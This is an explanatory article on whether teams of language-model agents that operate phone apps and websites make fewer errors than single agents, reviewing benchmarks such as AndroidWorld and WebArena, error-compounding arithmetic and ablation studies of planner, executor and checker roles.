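# Teams of language-model agents that operate mobile apps and websites: whether extra agents reduce errors

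## How language-model agents operate apps and websites

A language-model agent for apps and websites is a program that carries out a request in ordinary words by operating the screen as a person would. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives the current screen as input and selects the next tap, click or text to type, and ordinary code performs that action. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls such programs GUI agents, after the graphical user interface of windows, icons and buttons that they operate.

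Older automation tools for phones and computers follow fixed instructions. Apple's Shortcuts and the Android app Tasker run preset rules, and office tools replay recorded clicks. In *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain that these tools handle a narrow range of tasks because someone has to write each script, and it may stop working when an app changes its layout. A language-model agent needs no script because the model decides what to do at each screen. Any of these decisions can be wrong, and one request may take dozens, so many developers have split the work among several agents that plan, act and check one another to try to reduce errors.

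### The loop of observing, deciding and acting

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic cycle for agents on desktop computers, and phone and web agents follow the same one. The model receives the user's request and an observation of the screen, then replies with an action. Code carries out the action, the screen changes, and the model receives a new observation. The cycle ends when the model declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the first *OSWorld* experiments. The model that makes the decisions is called the agent's base model. The software around it, which supplies observations, stores the history and performs actions, is called the harness.

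An observation can be a screenshot, a text listing of the elements on the screen, or both. The listing usually comes from the accessibility tree, a description of buttons, links and text fields provided for screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) numbers every element, so a model given the line "[1582] Add to Cart" can answer "click [1582]". A model that works from only an unlabelled screenshot has to give coordinates instead. Finding the exact place that an instruction refers to is called grounding, and an agent with a good plan can still fail by tapping a few millimetres from the target.

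Suppose a user asks an agent to find the price of a blue kettle in a shopping app and text it to Maria. The first screenshot shows the home screen, and the model taps the shopping app. It then taps the search field, types "blue kettle" and presses enter. Its fifth action, tapping the right result, opens a page with the price. The model goes back to the home screen, opens the messaging app, taps Maria's name, types the price and taps send. After these ten actions, it declares the task done.

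The sixth action is difficult because the price leaves the screen and remains only in whatever history the harness keeps. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) found that agents of that time struggled with tasks like this, such as copying information from one app to another. Its agent, M3A, calls the model twice per step. In the first call, the model picks an action. In the second, it compares the screens before and after the action and writes a short summary of what the agent intended, whether it worked and what to try next. These summaries become the history. If the summary of the fifth action records "opened the product page" but omits the price, the model has no price to type four actions later.

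### One agent or several

M3A's second call is self-reflection, so by the usual convention M3A is still a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one in which all perception, planning and action happen in one sequential loop under one language model. A multi-agent system has several model-driven agents that communicate through messages, shared memory or a common coordinating procedure. The paper explicitly counts self-reflection as part of a single-agent system, since the same decision-maker is reviewing its own work.

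The line between single-agent and multi-agent systems is still disputed. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, describe a phone system from the company Minitap and call a component an agent only if it calls a language model. Their main design has five agents and three pieces of ordinary code. Read literally, that rule would make M3A's reviewing call a second agent. Liu and colleagues put "plan-then-act" systems in a separate class from both single-agent and multi-agent ones. These definitions affect comparisons, because counting reflection as part of the single agent gives a team a stronger baseline to beat.

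An agent can be defined as a language model called with its own instructions and context to do one job. Two or more agents form a team if they exchange messages or share state while working on the same task, even if they all run on the same base model. By contrast, developers train an end-to-end model to go from screenshot to action in one call per step, without helpers.

Most teams use some mixture of three roles.

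- A planner divides the task into subgoals, such as "find the price" and "text it to Maria", or keeps track of progress.
- An executor turns a decision or subgoal into taps, clicks, typing or code.
- A checker judges whether a step or the whole task succeeded; papers also call it a reflector, verifier, critic or judge.

### From step errors to task errors

The step error rate is the share of actions that are wrong. The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes, and the task error rate is one minus the success rate. The two error rates can differ widely. For example, an agent that gets nine of the ten actions in the kettle task right, but then sends the price to the wrong Maria, has a step error rate of 10% and fails the task.

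Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the standard calculation of how step errors compound. If every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. At a 2% error rate per step, the agent would complete a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) and a 50-step task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

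Solving the formula for task length shows that success falls to a level s after ln s divided by ln p steps. Success drops below one half at the 35th step if the step error rate is 2%, and at the 69th if it is 1%. Halving the step error rate about doubles the length of task an agent can manage, which is the arithmetic case for adding a checker even if it catches only some mistakes.

Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. They can often recover from mistakes. For example, an agent that opens the wrong product can press the back button. If an agent noticed and undid half of its mistakes, a 2% error rate per step would effectively fall to 1%, and success over 50 steps would rise from 36% to about 61%, minus any failures caused by the extra steps. But an agent can't undo some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

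Accuracy can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in one at a time. The task needed no planning, and most models were almost perfect on the first step. Within 15 turns, however, fewer than half of the totals kept by Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without reasoning, were still free of mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the history, the models made more errors afterwards. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

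Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested the assumption of constant accuracy more directly. In four experiments, Zhao asked two reasoning models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. Accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, was lower in the longer version every time. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop, so some of the apparent fatigue may come from the longer prompt.

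Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether an agent's chance of failing changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same declining curve. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Zhao used text exercises, so they do not measure how large these effects are on phone screens. Ord's constant-rate formula is still useful as a rough guide to why long tasks are hard.

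### How benchmarks measure success

Step errors are difficult to count in a working app because several routes may lead to the same result. Rawles and colleagues point out that this can make it misleading to score an agent against a recorded human demonstration. The main benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, instead score the outcome after letting the agent run.

AndroidWorld runs 116 tasks on an emulated phone and uses a random seed to vary the names, dates and texts in them. Code then inspects the phone's files and databases to score the agent. In one task, the agent must write a note and send its contents by text message; the code checks for the file and the message, and gives half credit for each. The best agent of Rawles and colleagues completed 30.6% of the tasks in 2024, against 80% for humans, and five systems on the public leaderboard now score 100%. AndroidWorld also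 includes MobileMiniWoB++, 92 small web exercises adapted to the phone. These are short interactions with simple page elements, so a planner can contribute little.

OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks in office programs, a browser, email and other software, including some that use several programs. Its 134 evaluation functions check things like the contents of a finished spreadsheet or whether the browser's cookies are gone. An agent also earns credit for recognising an impossible task.

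WebArena uses self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-sharing site and a shop's management pages, with a map and an encyclopedia to help. Because researchers control the sites, code can check most results in the page or the underlying database. A language model compares some free-text answers with the reference answer, but Andreux and colleagues used a majority vote of five model judges for these answers in *Surfer 2* (2025).

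On the live web, evaluators have no database to inspect, and pages change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 real websites, in *An Illusion of Progress?*. They had people judge the results of six agents and built a model judge, WebJudge, to replace the people in later work. WebJudge lists a task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with humans about 85% of the time. With that much disagreement, a gap of two or three points between a team and a single agent could come from WebJudge's mistakes if they favour one of them.

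*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains much longer tasks for the live web, such as comparing products across several shops. Each of the 200 tasks has a checklist averaging 6.1 items, and a model judges each item separately. On 120 runs that people had also marked, this method matched the human verdict on the whole task 93% of the time, compared with 75% for a single overall judgment. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied 69% of the items on average, but satisfied all of them on only 44.5% of the tasks. It took about 81 steps per task.

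| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent operates | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 20 apps on an emulated Android phone | Code |
| MobileMiniWoB++ | 92 | Small web exercises on an emulated phone | Code |
| OSWorld | 369 | Desktop programs on Ubuntu Linux | Code |
| WebArena | 812 | Self-hosted copies of websites | Mostly code; a model for some text answers |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live websites | People at first, now usually a model |
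| Odysseys | 200 | Live websites, several per task | A model, item by item |

When every attempt starts from the same state, a script can pass a code-based check by repeating recorded clicks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful runs on OSWorld and replayed the clicks blindly. The replay script scored 71.1% and the model itself 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script fell to 6.9% while the model reached 45.7%.

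### Repeated runs, ablations and confidence intervals

An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so researchers often run each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat them as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on performance. If an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, there are 120 ways to pick three of those runs, of which one contains only failures and 35 contain only successes. The task therefore scores 99% on pass@3 and 29% on pass^3, compared with a plain success rate of 70%.

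The "100% on AndroidWorld" in the subtitle of Favreau and colleagues' paper is a pass@3 score, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The same system had a mean success rate of 98.0% and a pass^3 score, which requires all three attempts to succeed, of 94.0%. D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k is poorly suited to app and web tasks. A programmer can generate three candidate programs and keep the one that works, but an agent's failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a setting.

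An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much the score changes. When Favreau and colleagues removed their system's scratchpad, a memory for notes, success on 90 AndroidWorld tasks went from 79.4% to 80.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 7.2. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines such an interval as one produced by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Because this interval includes zero, the experiment showed no clear effect of the scratchpad, though a moderate effect remains possible. An ablation measures what a part adds when all the others are present, so if two parts do the same job, removing either one alone may barely change the score.

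These intervals are wide because the benchmarks are small. An agent that solves 80% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks in one run has a margin of error of about seven points either way, even if the tasks are independent. D'Oro and colleagues warn that tasks in the same app are not independent, because they share menus and pitfalls, and that intervals which ignore this are too narrow. Rawles and colleagues saw M3A score 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different random seeds. In coding, Bjarnason and colleagues repeated whole evaluations ten times and found that the scores of identical agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A team's three-point lead over a single agent in one run may therefore be due to chance.

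### What an extra agent costs

Even a gain well outside the noise needs scrutiny, because each extra agent makes extra model calls, which take time and use tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work. The first version of Minitap's team took 281 seconds per task on the 90 AndroidWorld tasks, and the single agent took 137. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, placed a manager agent over up to four parallel workers. Success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 52.2% with a single agent to 55.6% with the team, while the median time per task rose from 18.5 to 33.6 minutes. The manager ran on a stronger model than the workers. When it ran on the same model as the workers, success was 52.4%, almost the same as for the single agent.

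A single agent with more time or the stronger model might also have improved. Kim and colleagues similarly criticise earlier comparisons in which teams and single agents had different prompts, tools or computing budgets. A higher score alone therefore does not show that dividing the work helped. To show that, a team must still make fewer errors than a single agent with the same base model, tools and budget, whether the budget is measured in tokens, model calls, steps, money or time.

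## Separate agents for planning and acting

In the most common division of labour, one agent plans and another taps and clicks. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, observe that web systems with an explicit plan more often split these jobs between two models than give both to one. A single agent can also plan by writing down its next few steps before it acts, so a separate planner has to reduce errors by more than this does to be worth adding.

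### Mobile-Agent-v2 and its three agents

On phones, the design goes back to *Mobile-Agent-v2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier team of agents for phone tasks, and built theirs to improve on Mobile-Agent, their own single agent. Late in a task, a single agent has to work out from a long sequence of screenshots and text how much of the task it has done and which facts from earlier screens it still needs. The researchers argued that models do this less well as the sequence grows. Among failed runs in English, the single agent's wrong or useless operations came mostly in the later stages, while the team's showed no obvious pattern.

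The team replaces the long history with a short written note. It has a planning agent (the planner), a decision agent (the executor) and a reflection agent (the checker), plus a memory unit that stores facts such as a price. Recognition tools also list the text and icons in each screenshot with their coordinates. If screen(t) stands for the screenshot at step t together with that list, one cycle looks like this:

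- progress(t) = Planner(instruction, operation(t−1), progress(t−1), memory(t−1))
- operation(t) = Executor(instruction, progress(t), memory(t−1), reflection(t−1), screen(t))
- memory(t) = Executor(instruction, memory(t−1), screen(t))
- reflection(t) = Checker(instruction, memory(t), operation(t), screen(t), screen(t+1))

The published formula for the operation uses the old note, progress(t−1), but Wang and colleagues describe the planner passing on the updated note. The second line follows their description.

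In the kettle task, the product page with the price is open at the sixth step. The planner runs on a text-only version of GPT-4 and is never given the screen. It receives the request, the last operation (a tap on a search result), its previous note and the memory, and writes a new note such as "searched for the blue kettle and opened its page". The executor runs on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images. It uses the note and the current screen to save the price to memory, then goes to the home screen.

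The checker, which also uses GPT-4V, then compares the screens from before and after the operation. It labels the operation correct, ineffective (nothing changed) or erroneous (the wrong page opened). After an erroneous operation, the system returns to the earlier page. It leaves both ineffective and erroneous operations out of the history. Three steps later, the executor can type the price to Maria even though the shop is no longer on screen.

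### What each part of Mobile-Agent-v2 contributed

Wang and colleagues tested both systems on 88 instructions, half in English on Android and half in Chinese on Harmony OS, Huawei's operating system. Half were basic, and half were advanced ones that require some experience with the app. The team completed 66 and the older single agent 38. They then removed the planner, the memory unit and the checker in turn. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the results are:

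| System | Basic (of 44) | Advanced (of 44) | Total (of 88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent, the older single agent | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 39 | 27 | 66 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 without the planner | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 without the memory unit | 34 | 20 | 54 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 without the checker | 38 | 24 | 62 |

Without the planner, the system completes 13 fewer basic tasks and 14 fewer advanced ones. Without the memory, it completes 5 and 7 fewer, and without the checker, 1 and 3 fewer. The planner's effect is too large to be chance. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 17 to 44 percentage points. The memory's effect is borderline significant. For the checker, the interval runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 9, so 88 tasks are too few to show whether it helped.

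Removing the planner also raised the share of wrong decisions, from 11% to 41% on basic instructions and from 20% to 57% on advanced ones. An agent that gets stuck may repeat the same wrong decision many times, so the rate of new mistakes was probably lower than these figures.

The ablation is hard to interpret because removing the planner may also have removed the executor's history. In the formulas, the progress note is the executor's only record of what it has done, so without the planner it would have had no history unless the raw list of operations replaced the note. An agent without a history would do badly whether or not planning needs a separate agent. A fairer baseline would be one agent with the same model, tools and memory that writes its own progress note. Favreau and colleagues later made a comparison closer to this with Minitap's phone system.

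The 66-to-38 result has a similar problem, because the new system also has better screen recognition. Its lead was much larger in Chinese (32 tasks against 12) than in English (34 against 26), as one would expect if GPT-4V read Chinese screens poorly and the text-recognition tool made up for it. However, the version without a planner kept all the recognition tools and solved only one more task than the old agent. Tasks that span several apps are the best test of the argument about long histories, but there were only eight, of which the team solved seven and the single agent four.

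Some of the remaining failures had little to do with how the agents divided the work. When Wang and colleagues gave the agents hand-written hints about operating the apps, only for the instructions they had failed, the total rose from 66 to 81. The base model also mattered a great deal. In a separate test of individual steps from basic instructions, the same agents chose correctly 93% of the time with GPT-4V and 38% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from the same period. Both models are now very old, so the planner's effect in 2024 is a poor guide to its effect today.

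Wang and colleagues also did not match the budgets. The team calls a model at least three times per operation, and the paper gives no figures for tokens, time or money. The experiment is good evidence that an agent needs a compact record of its progress, but it does not show whether a second agent has to write that record.

### Which role needs the strongest model

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, tested a similar team on websites to find out which role benefits most from a more capable model. At every step, their planner reads the task, the current page and some retrieved memories, then updates the plan and writes the next step. The executor, which they call the actor, turns that step into a click or typing. Unlike Mobile-Agent-v2's memory unit, the third agent, the memory manager, looks up summaries of earlier successful runs that resemble the current task and decides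 when to look for others.

The tests covered four sites (Amazon, Google Maps, Coursera and Allrecipes) from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The baseline was a single model that reasons briefly before each action. Replacing it with a planner and an executor on the same base model raised the success rate from 12.3% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and from 20.4% to 44.2% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three as a single agent, improved only from 36.0% to 40.7%. Adding the memory manager raised the success rate by another three to four percentage points for each model.

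The percentages imply about 170 tasks. With that many, the first two gains are much larger than chance variation would produce, but Gemini's is well within it. The three single agents' scores spanned 24 points, while the three planner-executor teams' scores spanned less than 4. The teams may have scored closer together because Gemini could already do what the planner added, in which case the gain from a planner would shrink as models improve. Or the 15-step limit on every system may have capped all the teams' scores at a similar level.

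One Amazon task shows how a planner can help. The single agent kept rewording its search until it reached its step limit. In the team, the planner responded to mixed results by instructing the executor to use the price filter in the sidebar.

Wu and colleagues next enlarged the model in one role at a time while keeping the other two fixed. They used Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and then Gemini 2.5 Pro. To the results from three of the sites they fitted the line

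success rate = α × log(model size in billions of parameters) + β

The slope α measures how fast success rises as the model grows. It was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the executor, 5.6 for the memory manager, and 15.6 when all three grew together.

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. A natural logarithm would predict 101% success for a team with 200 billion parameters in every role, so base 10 is more likely. With base 10, doubling the planner's size adds about 4.8 percentage points to the success rate, compared with 3.6 for the executor and 1.7 for the memory manager. If a team can have only one large model, the planner is therefore the best role for it, though the executor benefits three quarters as much from the same increase.

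These slopes are rough because each line is fitted to four model sizes, and Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The line for all three roles accounts for only 58% of the variation in the scores. If each role contributed separately, that line's slope would be close to 33.6, the sum of the other three slopes. Instead it is slightly below the planner's slope alone, so either the gains overlap almost completely or the line fits badly.

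### Training the planner and training a single agent

A team might look better only because nobody has trained the single agent for the job. Wu and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. They used 320 tasks on the same four websites. A larger Qwen model judged every run and gave it 1, 3 or 5 points. The planner made eight attempts at each task, and the training signal for an attempt was

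advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Training made plans from better-than-average attempts more likely and plans from worse ones less likely. It gave every step of an attempt the same credit, so it penalized sensible plans in failed attempts. The executor and memory manager did not change. For comparison, the researchers trained a single model on the same tasks with the same settings.

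The scores below are average success rates over nine groups of tasks. Four groups come from the WebVoyager sites used in training, and five come from other benchmarks and websites.

| Base model | Single agent | Trained single agent | Untrained team | Team with trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9% | 21.1% | 12.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 35.1% |
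| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 35.8% |

With the 7B model, the untrained team scored about the same as the trained single agent (27.4% against 26.1%), and the trained team scored higher than both. With the 3B model, the trained single agent beat the untrained team by almost nine percentage points, possibly because a model that small can't write useful plans without some training. With the newer 8B model, training the planner raised the team's score by less than one percentage point.

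The fairest comparison in the table is between the trained team and the trained single agent. The team leads by 2.9 points with the 3B model, 9.0 with the 7B and 5.5 with the 8B. But the team also has a memory bank, which Wu and colleagues filled with successful runs on the four sites used to train both systems. With the 7B model, the team leads by an average of 15.6 points on those sites and by only 3.7 on the other five groups. Since both systems trained on the four sites, familiarity from training alone doesn't explain the difference. The memory may account for part of it. Giving an untrained single 7B agent a memory of past runs raised its average from 12.5% to 21.7%, but the study did not include a trained single agent with the same memory as the team.

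The team also used more computation than the single agent, making three model calls per step instead of one. Wu and colleagues argue that the gains are larger than extra computation would produce, but they did not test a single agent with three calls per step. They report that the 7B team took about as long per task as the single agent, for example 154 seconds against 164 on Amazon. However, the success rates listed beside those times match those of the trained team, while the single agent was untrained. Training may have taught the team to finish sooner, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of using a team from the effect of training.

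The scoring is also a problem, because the Qwen model that gave rewards in training also judged most of the web tests. A planner that had learned to produce runs that this model scored highly would do well in both. The model's scores matched human markers' scores on 88% of 100 runs, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Training the planner alone worked better than the alternatives Wu and colleagues tried. Across the four WebVoyager sites, it gave an average success rate of 48%, against 40% for training only the executor and 41% for training one shared model to do both jobs. They did not try training two separate models together, which would have required about twice the resources. On desktop tasks from OSWorld, the untrained 8B team scored 22.1% and the single agent 18.1%, a gap that could easily be chance.

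### Plans made in advance and plans revised on the way

The planners in both of these teams update their work at every step. A planner can instead write one plan at the start for the executor to follow. This adds only one model call to the whole task, but the planner has to predict what the later pages will look like.

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, examined the timing of the plan without changing the number of agents. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on all 812 WebArena tasks in two ways. One version wrote a full plan first and kept it in view throughout, and the other chose each action as it went. In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The advance plan listed the right places to type in but left out switching the map to walking directions, although a person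 looking at the page would see that it was set to another mode.

The planning version carried out 58% of the steps in routes that Shahnovsky and Dror had recorded themselves, while the step-by-step version carried out 82%. After leaving the recorded route, the planning version returned to it 31% of the time, compared with 36% for the step-by-step version. It took an average of 20 steps per task, while the step-by-step version took 15 and the humans took 8. Its one clear advantage was that its actions more often matched the ones it had stated beforehand (89% against 82%). Some of the missing steps may be harmless, because a task can have several good routes, but the extra five steps per task are a real drawback.

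*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an executor that keeps following a fixed plan even after a search returns nothing. To avoid this, the system's planner writes a new plan after every action. For the request "follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the first plan can only include a step to identify that person. Once the contributors page is open, the new plan contains the name. The plan therefore also serves as memory, provided the planner copies over everything the executor will need.

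On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, a separate planner and executor raised success from 9.85% to 14.21% before any special training. After training, the version that replans reached 53.94%, 10.31 points above the version with a fixed plan. The planner that could replan was also trained on more data, so replanning accounts for only part of the difference.

*WebDART* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same model, GPT-4o without additional training, with and without replanning. The system splits a task into finding the right pages, extracting the information, and analysing it or acting on it. Its first plan is deliberately cautious, such as visiting every page of a product category. With replanning on, the system checks at each step whether the page offers a shortcut, such as a price filter or a menu for showing 36 products at a time instead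 of 12.

One test of replanning used WebChoreArena, a set of long, tedious tasks on WebArena's sites. On the shopping site, replanning raised success from 18.8% to 26.5% and cut the average number of navigation steps from 32.9 to 18.2. On the other three sites, success rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points, or one or two tasks per site. Replanning seems to help most where the first plan is wasteful and the site offers a quicker way. The step count excludes the model's work in reconsidering the plan, so token use fell less than the step count did.

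None of these experiments compares a planner-executor team with a single agent that revises its own plan. Zambrano and colleagues come closest. Their team's planner saw the request and the first screen, wrote a list of subgoals and took no further part. Their single agent wrote a new plan at every step and chose its next action from it. The budgets were similar because the team's planner added only one call per task.

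The researchers ran the team and the single agent on 158 WebArena tasks, five times each. With GPT-4.1-mini, both succeeded in 2.1% of attempts. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the team succeeded in 2.1% and the single agent in 2.8%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 3.0% and 3.7%. The standard errors were 0.5 to 0.8 points, so these differences are weak evidence that either setup is better. Several teams did better when the researchers mixed models and tried other ways of writing the plan. The highest score among the 36 combinations was 5.6%, from a Gemini team whose planner wrote a paragraph instead of a list, but the highest of so many scores will be partly luck.

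The scores are low because of how Zambrano and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only those that an agent without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. They conclude that any later success must be due to planning, but they never ran the agent without a plan on these tasks again. The number of unsolved tasks was still falling as they added attempts, from 188 after one round to 158 after five, so that agent would probably have solved a few more with further attempts. Agents using some form of planning solved 45 of the 158 at least once, but they needed 195 attempts per task.

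The single agent's failures show how an agent can lose track of what it has done when it plans and acts at once. Asked to reduce a product's price by 10%, it entered the correct price but did not save it, then kept cutting the price until it ran out of steps. In another task, it waited for directions on a map until the run ended, as if it had already pressed "Go".

Switching between full plans and single subgoals during a task may work slightly better than always using one or the other. In *WebUncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one agent estimates how unfamiliar and complicated the situation is. A second agent then writes a full plan if the estimate is low, or only the next subgoal if it is high. On 129 WebVoyager tasks, switching succeeded on 63.6%, compared with 56.6% for full plans and 58.1% for one subgoal at a time, a gain of seven to nine tasks. On WebArena, the three scores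 were 40.1%, 39.2% and 38.2%, and these differences are within the noise. Each estimate also requires another model call.

An agent that executes poorly can fail most tasks even with a correct plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on expert annotations and checked by people, for 104 tasks on live websites. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not exist.

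This result seems to contradict the finding that the planner matters most because the two studies draw the line between planning and acting in different places. The plans that Aghzal and colleagues supplied had about three subgoals each, such as opening the page for a particular park, and the executor had to work out the clicks needed to reach each one. In the team that Wu and colleagues built, the planner looks at every page and names the next step, so it makes many of the decisions that Aghzal and colleagues count as execution. Both results fit the view that the hard part is deciding what to do on the current page, whichever agent does it.

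Aghzal and colleagues also let the agents replan once after a failure. The revised plans were less similar to the human plans than the original ones were, but the agents completed more of their subgoals, probably because they had now seen the site. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest executor, gained very little. Replanning also gave each agent a second attempt at the task, and the researchers did not test how much a second attempt with the old plan would have helped.

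## Merging the roles back into one agent

Favreau and colleagues tested whether dividing the work helps by giving every job in Minitap's phone team to one agent and leaving most of the rest of the system as it was. They released their paper in February 2026 and revised it heavily in November.

Five of the eight authors work for Minitap, which sells automated app testing by an AI agent and so has a commercial interest in a good result. As precautions, the researchers scored every run with AndroidWorld's official code and made their system's code public. For the revision, they also discarded all their earlier results and reran the experiments, and several claims in the first version did not hold up.

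### How a task passes through the team

In the kettle task, the Planner would split the request into an ordered list of subgoals, such as "find the price of the blue kettle" and "text the price to Maria". It acts again only if a subgoal fails. The Orchestrator records whether each subgoal is pending, in progress, completed or failed, and starts the first one.

The system then works in cycles. The Contextor captures a screenshot, a list of the elements on the screen, and the date and time. The Cortex, which makes the main decisions, receives this with the current subgoal and a history of earlier decisions and their results. It might decide to tap the search field and type "blue kettle". The Executor turns that decision into calls to the phone-control tools, and ordinary code carries out the calls one at a time. If one call fails, the code cancels the rest, so the system doesn't type into a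 search field that never opened.

Once the product page is open, the Cortex can save the price to the scratchpad and mark the first subgoal as complete. The Orchestrator reviews that claim before it starts the second subgoal. Two more pieces of code, the Summarizer and Convergence, finish each cycle. The Summarizer deletes the oldest messages when there are more than 25. Depending on the subgoals' statuses, Convergence starts another cycle, calls the Planner for a new plan or moves to end the task.

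Three further mechanisms look for mistakes:

- After the system types something, code reads the text field back and compares it with the intended text.
- A loop detector, also code, looks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as three actions in a row that leave the screen unchanged. It warns the Cortex, and if it triggers again before the agent reaches a new screen, it marks the subgoal as failed.
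- Before the task ends, a goal verifier uses the Cortex's model to compare every part of the request with a fresh capture of the screen. A message that the agent has typed but not sent counts as unfinished. The verifier can send the task back to the Planner twice at most.

The count of five agents is debatable. The Contextor calls a language model only when the user has restricted the system to one app and a different app is open. The study's count of model calls includes none for the small model assigned to that role, so the Contextor probably ran only as code in these tests. Favreau and colleagues do not count the goal verifier as an agent, although it calls a model and has its own instructions and job.

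### The two single-agent versions

The study includes two single agents, both running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that the Cortex uses. The merged agent does the planning, tracking, deciding and executing itself. It keeps the screenshots, the scratchpad, the text comparison, the one-at-a-time execution and the goal verifier, but its loop detector is inactive. The bare agent has none of these mechanisms. Without screenshots, it works only from the listing of elements.

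Comparing the team with the bare agent therefore mixes the effect of dividing the work with the effects of vision and all the other mechanisms. To test the division of labour, the team has to be compared with the merged agent. That agent uses a strong model for every job, whereas the standard team uses cheaper models everywhere except in the Cortex, so better models don't explain the team's lead.

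The main experiment used 90 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the ones that run on Minitap's cloud emulators. Each version attempted every task twice, with the same two random seeds, for 180 runs per version. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 400 steps. A step is one pass through one part of the system. The team takes about six steps per cycle, so the step limit is unlikely to have favoured it.

| Version | Success rate | Change from the team, in points (95% interval) |
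|---|---|---|
| Team | 79.4% | |
| Merged agent | 53.3% | −26.1 (−35.6 to −16.7) |
| Bare agent | 41.7% | −37.8 (−47.8 to −27.8) |
| Team without the loop detector | 80.0% | +0.6 (−5.0 to +6.1) |
| Team without the text comparison | 78.9% | −0.6 (−7.2 to +6.7) |
| Team without the goal verifier | 76.1% | −3.3 (−10.6 to +3.3) |
| Team without one-at-a-time execution | 80.0% | +0.6 (−5.0 to +6.7) |
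| Team without combined screenshot and listing | 76.1% | −3.3 (−10.6 to +3.3) |
| Team without the scratchpad | 80.0% | +0.6 (−5.6 to +7.2) |

Merging the roles more than doubled the task error rate, from 20.6% (37 failed runs) to 46.7% (84 failed runs). Even the low end of the interval, a loss of 16.7 points, is a large effect. Every version failed two of the 90 tasks, one because the emulator's clock app doesn't match what the scoring code checks for, and the other because the scoring code checks for notes that differ from the source file. These two tasks lower all the scores by about two points and don't affect the gap.

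Most of the single-component ablations and other comparison runs came after the team's runs, so a change in the servers or models could have affected the results. To check, the researchers ran a control on all 90 tasks at a matching time. It differed by 5.6 points, which could be chance and is much less than 26 points.

Removing any one of the other components had no significant effect. But together they raised the success rate by 11.7 points (2.2 to 21.1), from 41.7% for the bare agent to 53.3% for the merged agent. Part of that gain may come simply from letting the agent see the screen.

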